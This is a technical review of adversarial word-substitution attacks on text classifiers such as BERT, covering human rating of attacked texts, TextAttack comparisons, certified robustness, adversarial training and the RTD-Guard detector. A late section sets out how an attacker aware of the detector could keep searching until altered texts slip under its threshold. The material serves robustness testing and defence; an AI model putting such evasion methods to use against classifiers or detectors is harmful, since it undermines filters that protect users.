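Human checks usually involved few judges. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks and found that three had no human check and only two reported more than ten participants. For their own study, they recruited 378 people and used nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, with texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and a film-review set. Participants first judged original and altered texts one at a time, then compared altered texts with their originals.

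Overall, they gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals. They suspected a computer in 60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of originals. The attacks differed widely:

| Texts | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
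| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| HowNet attack | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

With two labels, guessing would be right half the time, so readers could hardly recover the original sentiment from BAE's or CLARE's texts. They recovered it from TextFooler's texts almost as well as from the originals, but rated those texts only about halfway up the scale for meaning. This agrees with the earlier findings by Jin and colleagues that readers usually still see the same sentiment, and by Morris and colleagues that the meaning often changes. Asking readers only for the label would have missed the change in meaning.

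These averages probably make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are in normal use. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of editing, with up to 40% of the words changed, so heavily edited texts may be more common in their sample than in what an attack normally produces. More changed words made readers more suspicious and the meaning less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the right label.

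Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Their judgments also varied with their command of English. People with professional proficiency identified altered texts with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups. Native speakers rated the preservation of meaning lower than people with limited proficiency did.

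Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed the answers to their grammar question. They conclude that grammar errors do not make a text more suspicious, because readers suspected 44.6% of the texts marked "yes" and 73.0% of those marked "no". But the question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "no" should mean that it contains errors, and errors would then make readers much more suspicious. The same reversal would also explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors when more words had changed, while LanguageTool found more. The published figure of 38.9% for altered texts with errors may therefore be the share without errors.

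Showing readers both versions and asking them a separate question avoids this problem. Readers said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained errors that the originals did not. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, so an automatic check cannot replace asking readers.

### Attackers who can accept a clumsy text

One reply to these findings is that they may not matter to real attackers. Someone posting abuse wants the target to understand the insult and may not mind if the sentence looks odd. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should use security tasks and follow the goals of real attackers, and they simulate such attackers with simple rules.

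How useful TextFooler is depends on what the attacker needs. The 85.9% in the table suggests that most of its texts would work if the attacker only needs to get the opinion across, but the 61.5% suggests that most would not if the attacker has to avoid suspicion. Phishing is closer to the second case, since awkward wording can warn the recipient.

It does much less for attacks such as BAE and CLARE, whose texts often fail to convey even the original sentiment. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to know how much a classifier depends on exact wording, because that test needs edits that keep the meaning. The tester should therefore decide before the attack which properties an example needs, but still measure the others so that readers with a different attacker in mind can use the results.

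### A protocol for rating adversarial texts

The questionnaire by Dyrmishi and colleagues is a good model, with clearer wording for grammar and the highlighting that Morris and colleagues used. Four questions are enough:

| Property | What the judge sees | Question | Result for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One text | Which category fits this text? (with "can't tell" as an option) | Passes if most judges choose the original label |
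| Suspicion | One text | Did a person write this, or has a computer altered it? | Share of judges who suspect it |
| Meaning | Both versions, changes highlighted | Do the changes preserve the meaning of the original? (1 to 5) | Passes if the average is at least 4 |
| Grammar | Both versions | Do the changes introduce grammar errors? | Passes if most judges say no |

An example can be valid even if it makes readers suspicious, because only some attackers need to avoid suspicion. The pass marks are conventions, so the tester should set them before seeing any answers.

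1. Draw a random sample of successful examples from each attack, without favouring lightly or heavily edited ones. With 100 texts, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.
2. Mix in an equal number of unaltered texts for the single-text questions. No judge should see both versions of a text at this stage.
3. Ask the single-text questions first, with the label before suspicion. A judge who has already compared two versions knows what the edits look like.
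4. Show the whole text for the label. For meaning, show long texts as short passages around each change, because judges may skip the details of two long documents that are nearly identical.
5. Use at least five judges per text, and choose people who resemble the classifier's real readers.
6. Include pairs with obvious answers, and exclude judges who get them wrong.
7. Report the result for each question, the same figures for the originals, and the agreement among judges for altered and original texts separately.

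The pairs with obvious answers also show whether the instructions are clear. Hauser and colleagues included "sofa" and "couch" as a pair that preserves meaning and "good" and "bad" as one that does not. In a first trial, many workers accepted "good" and "bad", apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words suit the context.

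Having people check meaning can be inexpensive. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating, so ten ratings for each of 100 texts cost $60. Rating every successful adversarial example in a large test would cost far more, so most testers rate a sample and use the results to correct the overall success rate.

### Language models as additional judges

A language model can answer the same four questions about every successful example, but its answers need checking against people's. In the attacks by Sultana and colleagues, for example, one model gave high scores to mere fragments. A model can also agree with people about which attack is better, as GPT-4 did in the test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, and still be wrong about many individual texts.

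The tester can use the human sample for this check. The tester should give the model the same texts and questions that people received, including the unaltered texts, and compare the answers separately for texts that people accepted and texts that they rejected, because overall agreement can mislead. If people reject 60 of 100 texts, a model that rejects everything agrees with them 60% of the time but is useless as a judge. A model that accepts 36 of the 40 valid texts and rejects 48 of the 60 invalid ones agrees 84% of the time, yet 12 of the 48 texts it accepts are invalid. The tester also has to repeat the check for each new kind of attack, because a model that detects a wrong synonym may still miss a deleted sentence.

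## Running a robustness test and reporting it

A robustness test estimates how often a stated kind of attacker could make a classifier fail with valid edits. The attack supplies a success rate, the human check supplies the share of successes that are valid, and the test combines them. It takes seven steps:

1. Write down the question that the test should answer.
2. Choose the access, the goal and the query budget that fit the question.
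3. Fix the constraints, and try them out on texts that will not be in the test.
4. Draw the test texts at random and record which ones the model labels correctly.
5. Run several attacks on the correctly labelled texts, with the same constraints and budget.
6. Have people rate a random sample of the successes, and correct the success rate.
7. Report the result with every setting that affected it.

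The question decides most of the rest, as these three examples show.

| Question | Access | Goal | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a spammer get past this filter? | Label only | Spam labelled as legitimate | As many tries as a spammer would get |
| How badly can our own model fail? | Gradients and scores | Any wrong label | As many as computing time allows |
| Is the new version more robust than the old one? | The same for both | The same for both | The same for both |

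A thousand test texts give a margin of error of about three percentage points on a success rate near 50%. Some attacks are too slow for that many. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used only 100 IMDB reviews for some comparisons because the genetic and HowNet attacks can take over four days to finish 1,000.

The same paper shows why testing with one attack is not enough. A recurrent network trained on 3,000 SST-2 sentences had an accuracy of 77.3% before any attack, 64.6% after HotFlip, 25.5% after BAE and 2.2% after TextFooler. A tester who had run only HotFlip would have thought the network fairly robust, although HotFlip is the only one of the three that uses gradients. The version of HotFlip in this test limits the number of words it can change.

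When several attacks are combined, a text counts as broken if any of them breaks it. If one attack breaks 300 texts and another breaks 250, including 150 that the first also breaks, the two together break 400.

### TextAttack's four parts

The TextAttack toolkit builds every attack from four parts. The next table lists these parts for TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

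| Part | What it does | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides whether a text fools the model, and scores how close it comes | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Reject unacceptable edits | Word-vector similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Word-vector distance, language model, at most 20% of words changed |
| Transformation | Proposes edits | Counter-fitted neighbours | Counter-fitted neighbours |
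| Search method | Chooses which edits to try and keep | Greedy, by word importance | Genetic |

The attacks differ in two of their four parts, so one could have a higher success rate because of its search or because its constraints are looser. Finding out which requires a test that changes one part and keeps the other three fixed.

Two attacks can also be hard to compare even when they share a search method. In 2020, eight of the toolkit's 16 attacks used the same greedy search with a word ranking, including BAE and BERT-ATTACK, which both take their candidates from BERT. But the toolkit's BAE required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 within a window of 15 words, while its BERT-ATTACK required only 0.2 over the whole text. Running both with these settings therefore shows little about which attack has the better candidates.

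TextAttack can print all of an attack's settings, and the tester should copy this printout into the report. If the tester wants to compare search methods, the constraints should also be active during the search. If the tester only discards unacceptable texts afterwards, an attack may fail even though it could have found an acceptable edit with the constraints active.

### Changing only the search method

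Morris and colleagues used the toolkit to find out why TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's. They ran both search methods against BERT on 1,000 MR texts, once with TextFooler's constraints and once with TextFooler-Adj's stricter ones.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
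| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TextFooler-Adj | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TextFooler-Adj | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

With the same constraints, genetic search did slightly better than greedy search. TextFooler's published advantage therefore came from its looser constraints. Replacing the search method changed the success rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, while replacing the constraints changed it by more than 80. Under the strict constraints, the two searches differed by at most 14 texts out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

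Comparing figures from separate papers would not have settled this. Three published success rates for TextFooler against BERT on MR are 86.6%, from the figures of Jin and colleagues, 88.7%, from the toolkit's first paper, and 91.1%, from the table above. They differ by more than the two search methods do. For other attacks the gap between the original result and the toolkit's is wider still:

| Attack and victim | Original success rate | Toolkit's success rate |
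|---|---|---|
| BAE, BERT on MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| HowNet attack, BERT on SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler, BERT on AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| Genetic attack, recurrent network on IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |

*TextAttack* explains some of these gaps. Its genetic attack is a faster version with stricter language checks, and its HowNet attack combines three synonym lists that the original kept separate. The victim models were also trained separately. A tester comparing a new attack with an old one should therefore run both on the same trained model rather than take the old attack's result from its paper.

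### Correcting the success rate for invalid examples

Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test texts correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 460 of those 920. The attack success rate is 460 divided by 920, or 50%. The after-attack accuracy is 46%, because the classifier still labels 460 of the 1,000 texts correctly.

The tester now draws 100 of the 460 successes at random, and people judge 40 of them valid on label, meaning and grammar. If $N$ is the number of test texts, $c$ the number correct before the attack, $b$ the number broken and $v$ the valid share, then

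$$\text{confirmed success rate} = \frac{v\,b}{c}, \qquad \text{confirmed accuracy} = \frac{c - v\,b}{N}.$$

Here $v\,b$ is 0.4 × 460, or 184 texts.

| Measure | Before the human check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken texts | 460 | about 184 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | about 20% |
| After-attack accuracy | 46% | about 73.6% |

The corrected figures are estimates, since nobody has rated the other 360 successes. The usual 95% margin for a share $v$ in a sample of $n$ texts is

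$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} = 0.096.$$

The valid share is therefore between about 30% and 50%, so the confirmed success rate is between 15% and 25% and the accuracy is between 69% and 78%. The 1,000 texts are also a sample of everything the classifier might receive, but including the sampling error from this widens the range for the success rate by only about 0.2 percentage points on each side. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the sample of successes that people rated, so a tester with time to spare should have more successes rated before attacking more texts.

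These margins do not account for mistakes by the judges. If the judges also reject a tenth of the unaltered texts, some of the 60 rejected examples were probably no worse than ordinary text.

Even without sampling error, 20% would understate the classifier's weakness. An attack such as TextFooler stops at its first success. In the earlier headline about a private team's spaceflight, it might replace "team" with "remit" and stop without testing whether "squad" combined with some other change would also have worked. The judges then reject the example, and the text counts as unbroken although a valid adversarial example may exist. A different search or better candidates might also break some of the 460 texts on which the attack failed.

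The tester can recover part of this loss by running a stricter attack on the 60 texts whose examples the judges rejected, then having people rate the new examples. If the attack finds valid adversarial examples for 15 of these texts, the valid share of the sample rises from 40 to 55 out of 100, the confirmed success rate rises to 27.5%, and the accuracy falls to 66.7%.

### Upper bounds from attacks and lower bounds from certificates

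A text is robustly classified if the model labels it correctly and no valid edit changes that label. Each confirmed adversarial example proves that one text is not robustly classified. In the example, therefore, at most 73.6% of texts are robustly classified, apart from sampling error, and a better attack can only lower that limit. The uncorrected 46% is not an upper limit, because some of the 460 broken texts may still be robustly classified.

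Certified methods work from the other side. They prove that no edit from a defined set can change a text's label, so the share of texts with such a proof is a lower bound. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, distinguish four kinds of accuracy, which always come in this order when they refer to the same texts and the same set of edits:

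$$\text{ordinary} \;\ge\; \text{under attack} \;\ge\; \text{exhaustive} \;\ge\; \text{certified}.$$

Exhaustive accuracy is the true value, but finding it requires testing every allowed version of each text. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three typos from neighbouring keys. With synonyms, there can be far too many to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word and counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions per IMDB review.

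Both teams use interval bound propagation to avoid checking every combination of substitutes. The method draws a box around the vectors of a word and all its allowed substitutes, then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each value in the network for any point in the box. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case these bounds allow, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

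In an invented one-word example with two-dimensional vectors, "film" is at $(1,1)$, "movie" is at $(2,1)$ and "picture" is at $(1,3)$. The correct label leads by $4.5 - x - y$ for a word at $(x,y)$.

| Point | Lead of the correct label |
|---|---|
| film (1, 1) | 2.5 |
| movie (2, 1) | 1.5 |
| picture (1, 3) | 0.5 |
| Worst corner of the box (2, 3) | −0.5 |

All three words keep the correct label, but the box also contains the point $(2,3)$, where no word lies and the label changes, so the method cannot certify this text. The text is still robust, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a failure.

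If the attacker can change only a few words, a separate box for each word is especially loose, because together the boxes cover texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape with one corner for each single edit, stretched in proportion to the number of edits allowed. The check then takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

The boxes grow with every layer, which limits the method to small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals became too loose to use on BERT. Its own method certified 76.45% of texts on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes another approach, which works with any model because it treats the classifier as a closed box. Methods of this kind, such as SAFER, classify many randomly reworded copies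 of a text and derive the guarantee from the statistics of the answers. The rewording can lower ordinary accuracy, which fell from 96% to 82% for SAFER in one 2022 comparison.

If 60% of texts are certified and 73.6% survive a confirmed attack that uses the same set of edits, the true share of robust texts lies between those two figures. But a certificate covers only its own set of edits, and an attacker can use others. A certificate for synonym replacement, for example, does not cover a rewritten sentence. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list an accuracy of 9.5% for SAFER with BERT under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. This is probably because TextFooler used replacements outside the set that SAFER was built for.

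### S-GBT: an attack result called a certificate

Bouri and Saoud's own method, the growth bound matrix (GBM), limits how fast a network's output can change. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is the steepest possible slope of output $i$ with respect to input number $j$, anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit shifts the input numbers by $\delta_j$, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

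Training then keeps the entries of $M$ small. The successor, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, adds limits $T_{ijk}$ on curvature, that is, on how fast the slopes themselves change:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

The paper says that this gives tighter certified robustness, but for any given model the new limit cannot be tighter, because it is the old limit plus a term that is never negative. With one input, $M = 0.2$, $T = 0.1$ and a shift of 2, the GBM limit is 0.4 and the S-GBT limit is 0.6. Including curvature would help if the formula used the actual slope at the original text instead of $M$. If that slope were 0.05, the limit would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Penalising curvature during training may still make a model more robust, but this has to be tested by experiment.

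Each formula also covers only one part of the network, either a single recurrent step or the convolutional layer. To certify a label, one would have to extend the limits to the final scores and compare them with the correct label's lead. Neither paper reports the share of texts for which this succeeds.

*S-GBT* reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics. This figure is the network's accuracy under the HowNet attack, so, like any other attack result, it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. It was also measured on 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly. The network's accuracy on the whole test set was only 63.3%, so its accuracy under attack is about 57% of all texts (0.907 × 0.633).

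The paper compares the 90.7% with 67.3% for GBM and reports a gain of 23.4 points. But Bouri and Saoud measured GBM on 1,000 randomly drawn texts, apparently including those it got wrong. The next table compares both methods on the same basis for the HowNet attack.

| Network and test set | S-GBT before attack | S-GBT under attack, as printed | S-GBT under attack, all texts | GBM under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
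| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! Answers | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |
| Convolutional, IMDB | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |

GBM is ahead in all four rows and, after the same conversion, under the paper's two other attacks. The printed figures in the third row are a warning sign, because they show 92.3% accuracy after an attack and 79.4% before it, and accuracy on the same texts cannot be higher under attack.

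### Counting single-word failures

An attack success rate records whether an attack found a way to break each text, but not how many ways there were. Xu and colleagues, who developed the single-word attack SP-Attack, propose a measure that counts them. For each word $w$ in the model's vocabulary $V$, they take the share of correctly classified texts that $w$ can flip when it replaces one word, in whichever position works. They call this share $\kappa(w)$ and define the model's robustness as

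$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w),$$

which is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word cannot flip the text.

Three texts and a vocabulary of four words make 12 pairs. If three of the pairs are flips, $\rho$ is 75%, regardless of how the flips are distributed. But an attacker can break only one text if all three flips are in the same text, and can break all three if each text has one flip. This is how BERT could have a $\rho$ of 90.9% on AG News while SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of texts. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, the other 9.1% is about 2,700 words per text, on average, that change the label.

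Estimating $\rho$ can show differences in robustness that accuracy does not. BERT's accuracy was similar on AG News (93.7%) and a hate-speech set (94.5%), but its estimated $\rho$ was 91.5% on AG News and 72.6% on the hate-speech set.

Computing $\rho$ exactly took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for MR. Xu and colleagues therefore use gradients to pick the replacements most likely to work and stop after a long run of failures. This misses some flips, so the estimate is always at or above the true value. For MR, the estimate was 86.4% and the exact value was 83.8%. Both figures are for training texts. The estimate on test texts was only 77.2%, so a tester should use test texts.

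A more serious limitation is that $\rho$ ignores meaning and grammar. If the model changes its answer when "good" is replaced with "bad" in a review, that counts as a flip, even though the answer should change. $\rho$ is useful for comparing versions of a classifier, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to valid edits.

### Settings that make a model look robust

Overconfidence and misleading gradients can each cause an attack to miss a model's weakness. To guard against overconfidence, the tester should apply the temperature correction that Raina and colleagues recommend, and choose the temperature using labelled texts from outside the training and test sets.

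A label-only attack is a useful cross-check because rescaling the scores cannot affect it. If it often succeeds where a score-based attack with the same constraints fails, the score-based result probably overstates the model's robustness because the scores guide the attack poorly.

Unequal query budgets distort comparisons between attacks. For instance, SEP-Attack's large lead on long reviews came partly from limiting its rivals to 100 queries. Genetic search's win over greedy search depended just as much on the budget, because it used an average of 3,226 queries and would have completed very little of its search with 100.

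The easiest way to report success rates for several query budgets is to record how many queries each success took. If an attack stops at its first success and its search doesn't depend on the budget, one long run also gives the success rate for every smaller budget. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 460 of 920 texts within 1,000 queries, 210 of them within the first 100. Its success rate is 50% with a budget of 1,000 queries and 23% with a budget of 100.

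Another mistake is to measure one model's robustness with adversarial examples made for a different model. Suppose an attack on model A produces 460 examples that A mislabels, and model B labels 380 of them correctly. This measures how well A's examples transfer to B, but it doesn't show that B is more robust. The attack selected these texts because A mislabeled them, without testing them on B. A new attack on B, starting from the original texts, might produce just as many examples that B mislabels.

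Developers can easily make the mistake of comparing an updated classifier with the old version on examples that fooled the old version. Those examples are worth keeping to check that old failures have not come back, but comparing the two versions requires running a new attack on each.

### Reporting checklist

A reader should be able to recalculate every percentage in the report and run the same test again. That requires the following details:

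| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | Who the attacker is, or what the developers want to know |
| Victim model | Version, training data, and accuracy before the attack for each label |
| Test texts | Source, number, average length and method of selection |
| Attacker | Access, goal, query budget, and any surrogate models with their training data |
| Attacks | Program and version, source of candidates, search method and random seed |
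| Constraints | Every threshold and its formula, and whether each check uses the original text or the previous version |
| Counts | Texts tested, texts correct before the attack, and texts broken by each attack and by all of them together |
| Queries | Average per text, success rate at several budgets, and any queries used in preparation |
| Human check | Number of examples rated, questions, judges, agreement, and the same results for unaltered texts |
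| Corrected result | Confirmed success rate and accuracy, with their margins of error |
| Cross-checks | Temperature used, and results of an attack without gradients and one without scores |
| Certificates | Share of texts with a proof, and the exact set of edits that the proof covers |
| Examples | All original and altered texts, or a random sample if they are too sensitive to publish in full |

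## What the tests show about retrained models and large language models

A developer whose classifier fails a robustness test can add the adversarial examples to its training data, with their original labels, and train it again. Published results differ on whether this adversarial training helps, even for the same attack on the same test set.

### Two tests of retraining on MR

TextFooler's developers attacked BERT on the MR training sentences, added the altered sentences it misclassified to the training set, and trained BERT from scratch. When they ran TextFooler on the retrained model, its accuracy fell to 18.7%, compared with 11.5% for the original model. The attack also changed more of the words, 21.0% instead of 16.7%. On SNLI, retraining raised accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 8.3%.

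Morris and colleagues repeated the MR experiment with five random seeds to show chance differences between training runs. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the 9,595 training sentences, and the stricter TextFooler-Adj produced 825. Retraining with either set did not significantly change BERT's robustness, which agrees with an earlier result by Alzantot and colleagues. Robustness varied a lot between seeds, and even between epochs (passes through the training data). Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's developers may have trained one model of each kind, and that the retrained one happened to be more robust.

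The choice of test texts can't explain the original gain from 11.5% to 18.7%. That gain is 7.2 percentage points, and the margin of error on it with 1,000 texts is about three points. But the margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which a tester can measure only by training several models.

Invalid examples may also limit how much retraining helps. When TextFooler changes "riveting" to "baffling" in a positive review, the altered review goes into the training set still labelled positive, so the model trains on a wrong label. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts, while the much smaller set from TextFooler-Adj slightly raised it.

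### A2T and fresh examples

Both experiments used a fixed set of examples made against the original model. A2T, the gradient-ranking attack by Yoo and Qi, is part of a training method that keeps producing new ones. The method looks for model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of

$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)$$

over the training texts, where $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the altered version of text $x$ that the attack finds. Because $A$ depends on $\theta$, an example that fooled the model at the start may be useless later. Ideally the attack would run after every small update, but that would take too long. Yoo and Qi train for one ordinary epoch and then for three more, and before each of these three they attack the current model until they have new examples equal to 20% of the training set. Using more examples did not make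 BERT more robust on IMDB.

The table shows the attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. Each model was trained with three seeds and attacked on 1,000 texts.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
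| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| HowNet attack | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

Retraining on adversarial examples helped most against the attack that generated them. On IMDB, it also helped against the other four attacks, including PWWS and the HowNet attack, which take their synonyms from different sources. On MR, TextFooler's success rate barely changed, consistent with the result from Morris and colleagues. On Yelp, it rose slightly. Accuracy on unaltered text improved by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all three test sets.

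A2T and TextFooler use the same counter-fitted vectors, but A2T applies stricter limits, so TextFooler can still make looser replacements that weren't in the model's training data. That probably explains why the gains against TextFooler are smaller than those against A2T. It doesn't explain why the gains were so much larger on IMDB than on Yelp, whose reviews are also long.

Part of the gain may come from training on more varied text. When Yoo and Qi added back-translated copies of the training texts instead of adversarial examples, A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. To measure what the attack itself contributes, a developer would therefore need to train a comparison model on ordinary paraphrases.

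The source of the replacement words also matters. A version of the method that takes its candidates from BERT lowered ordinary accuracy on all four test sets, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi blame these results on the many BERT candidates that change a sentence's meaning.

The same study shows that testing a retrained model only on old adversarial examples can make it look much more robust than it is. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT on IMDB, and the A2T-trained model classified 94.0% of them correctly. But a new TextFooler attack on that model succeeded on 66.0% of texts. On MR, the retrained model classified 57.6% of the old examples correctly, but a new attack succeeded on 90.6% of texts.

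### Random synonyms in training and in use

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, train on texts with random synonym replacements instead of examples from an attack. They randomly reword each training text anew in every epoch. The trained classifier also rewords each incoming text at random before classifying it. The table gives a recurrent network's accuracy under PWWS, with adversarial training on PWWS examples for comparison.

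| Training | IMDB | AG News | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.3% | 63.0% | 29.1% |
| Adversarial examples | 29.3% | 72.8% | 39.3% |
| Random synonyms | 82.2% | 84.2% | 64.3% |

Adversarial training gave the recurrent network modest gains, but it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy under attack on IMDB from 13.5% to 10.5%. Random synonyms worked far better and only slightly reduced the recurrent network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews, from 88.8% to 87.0%.

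The random rewording also adds noise to the attack's measurements, so these figures may overstate the gain in robustness. Suppose an edit lowers the model's confidence by 0.05, while the random rewording typically shifts it by 0.10 in either direction. The attacker can then learn almost nothing about the edit's effect from a single query. If the attacker submits the same text 100 times and averages the answers, the typical error falls to $0.10/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, which is small enough to detect the effect. None of the three attacks that Wang and Wang used repeats queries in this way. A fair test of a randomised classifier should include an attack that does.

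### Detecting altered texts with RTD-Guard

Instead of changing the classifier, a developer can try to recognise altered texts and reject them or pass them to a person. *RTD-Guard* does this with ELECTRA, a language model from 2020 that learned to tell which words in a sentence another model had replaced. The method needs no adversarial examples and no access to the classifier's internals:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for every token in the text, the probability that it is a replacement.
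2. The detector hides the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It submits the full text and the version with hidden tokens to the classifier.
4. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes too much.

If $c$ is the label that the classifier gives the full text $x$, and $x^m$ is the version with hidden tokens, the score is

$$S = \left(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\right)^2,$$

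where $f(x)_c$ is the confidence in $c$. The default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence. In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label switched from Science/Technology to World, with 54% confidence. After the detector hid parts of these words, BERT returned to Science/Technology with 96% confidence. The confidence in World had therefore fallen to 4% or less, which makes $S$ at least 0.25.

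The paper tests the detector on examples from TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TextFooler-Adj on three test sets. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial ones. A simpler detector, which flags texts to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability, caught 69.5% of TextFooler's examples on AG News and only 23.0% of BAE's, whose replacements fit their context better.

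A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for everyday use. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 incoming texts are adversarial and the detector catches 975 of them. It also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 ordinary texts, so only 9% of the flagged texts are adversarial. The detector also slows the system down. Checking 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds, about four times as long as classifying them.

Hiding the words that matter most to the classifier works less well, because in an ordinary review those words often express the opinion. If a detector hides "terrible" in an unaltered review, the classifier's confidence in the negative label drops and the detector raises a false alarm. ELECTRA tends to pick out words that look out of place, such as rare names, and hiding those usually has little effect on the prediction.

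### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks in the *RTD-Guard* tests all targeted BERT without the detector. They generally stop soon after the label changes, which leaves texts like the one BERT assigned to World with 54% confidence. Hiding a few words easily tips such a text back. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep searching until the text meets two conditions:

$$F(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad S(x_{adv}) \le 0.09.$$

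If the confidence in the wrong label is 90% and falls to 65% when the detector hides its five tokens, $S$ is 0.0625 and the text passes. The attacker can download ELECTRA and use it to discard suspicious candidates before sending any queries. Rewriting the whole sentence may also work, since the new sentence doesn't have to contain any word that looks like a replacement. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can treat every rejected text as a failed attempt and keep searching.

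*RTD-Guard* reports no attack that also targets the detector, so its detection rates hold only for attackers who ignore the detector. To measure protection against attackers who try to evade it, a tester should attack the classifier and detector together and count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the text and the detector doesn't flag it. The result should be judged alongside how many ordinary texts the detector flags, because a detector that flagged every text would also stop every adversarial example.

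### Language models trained as classifiers

A developer can use a large language model to classify texts either by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples, or by describing the categories in a prompt. Small fine-tuned models remain attractive because they are fast and often just as accurate. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT correctly classified 98.4% of 1,000 texts from a set called Assassin. Two older language models with about 7 billion parameters, given only a prompt, scored 95.6% (Mistral-7B) and 98.1% (LLaMA-7B). These scores are for unaltered texts and do not measure robustness.

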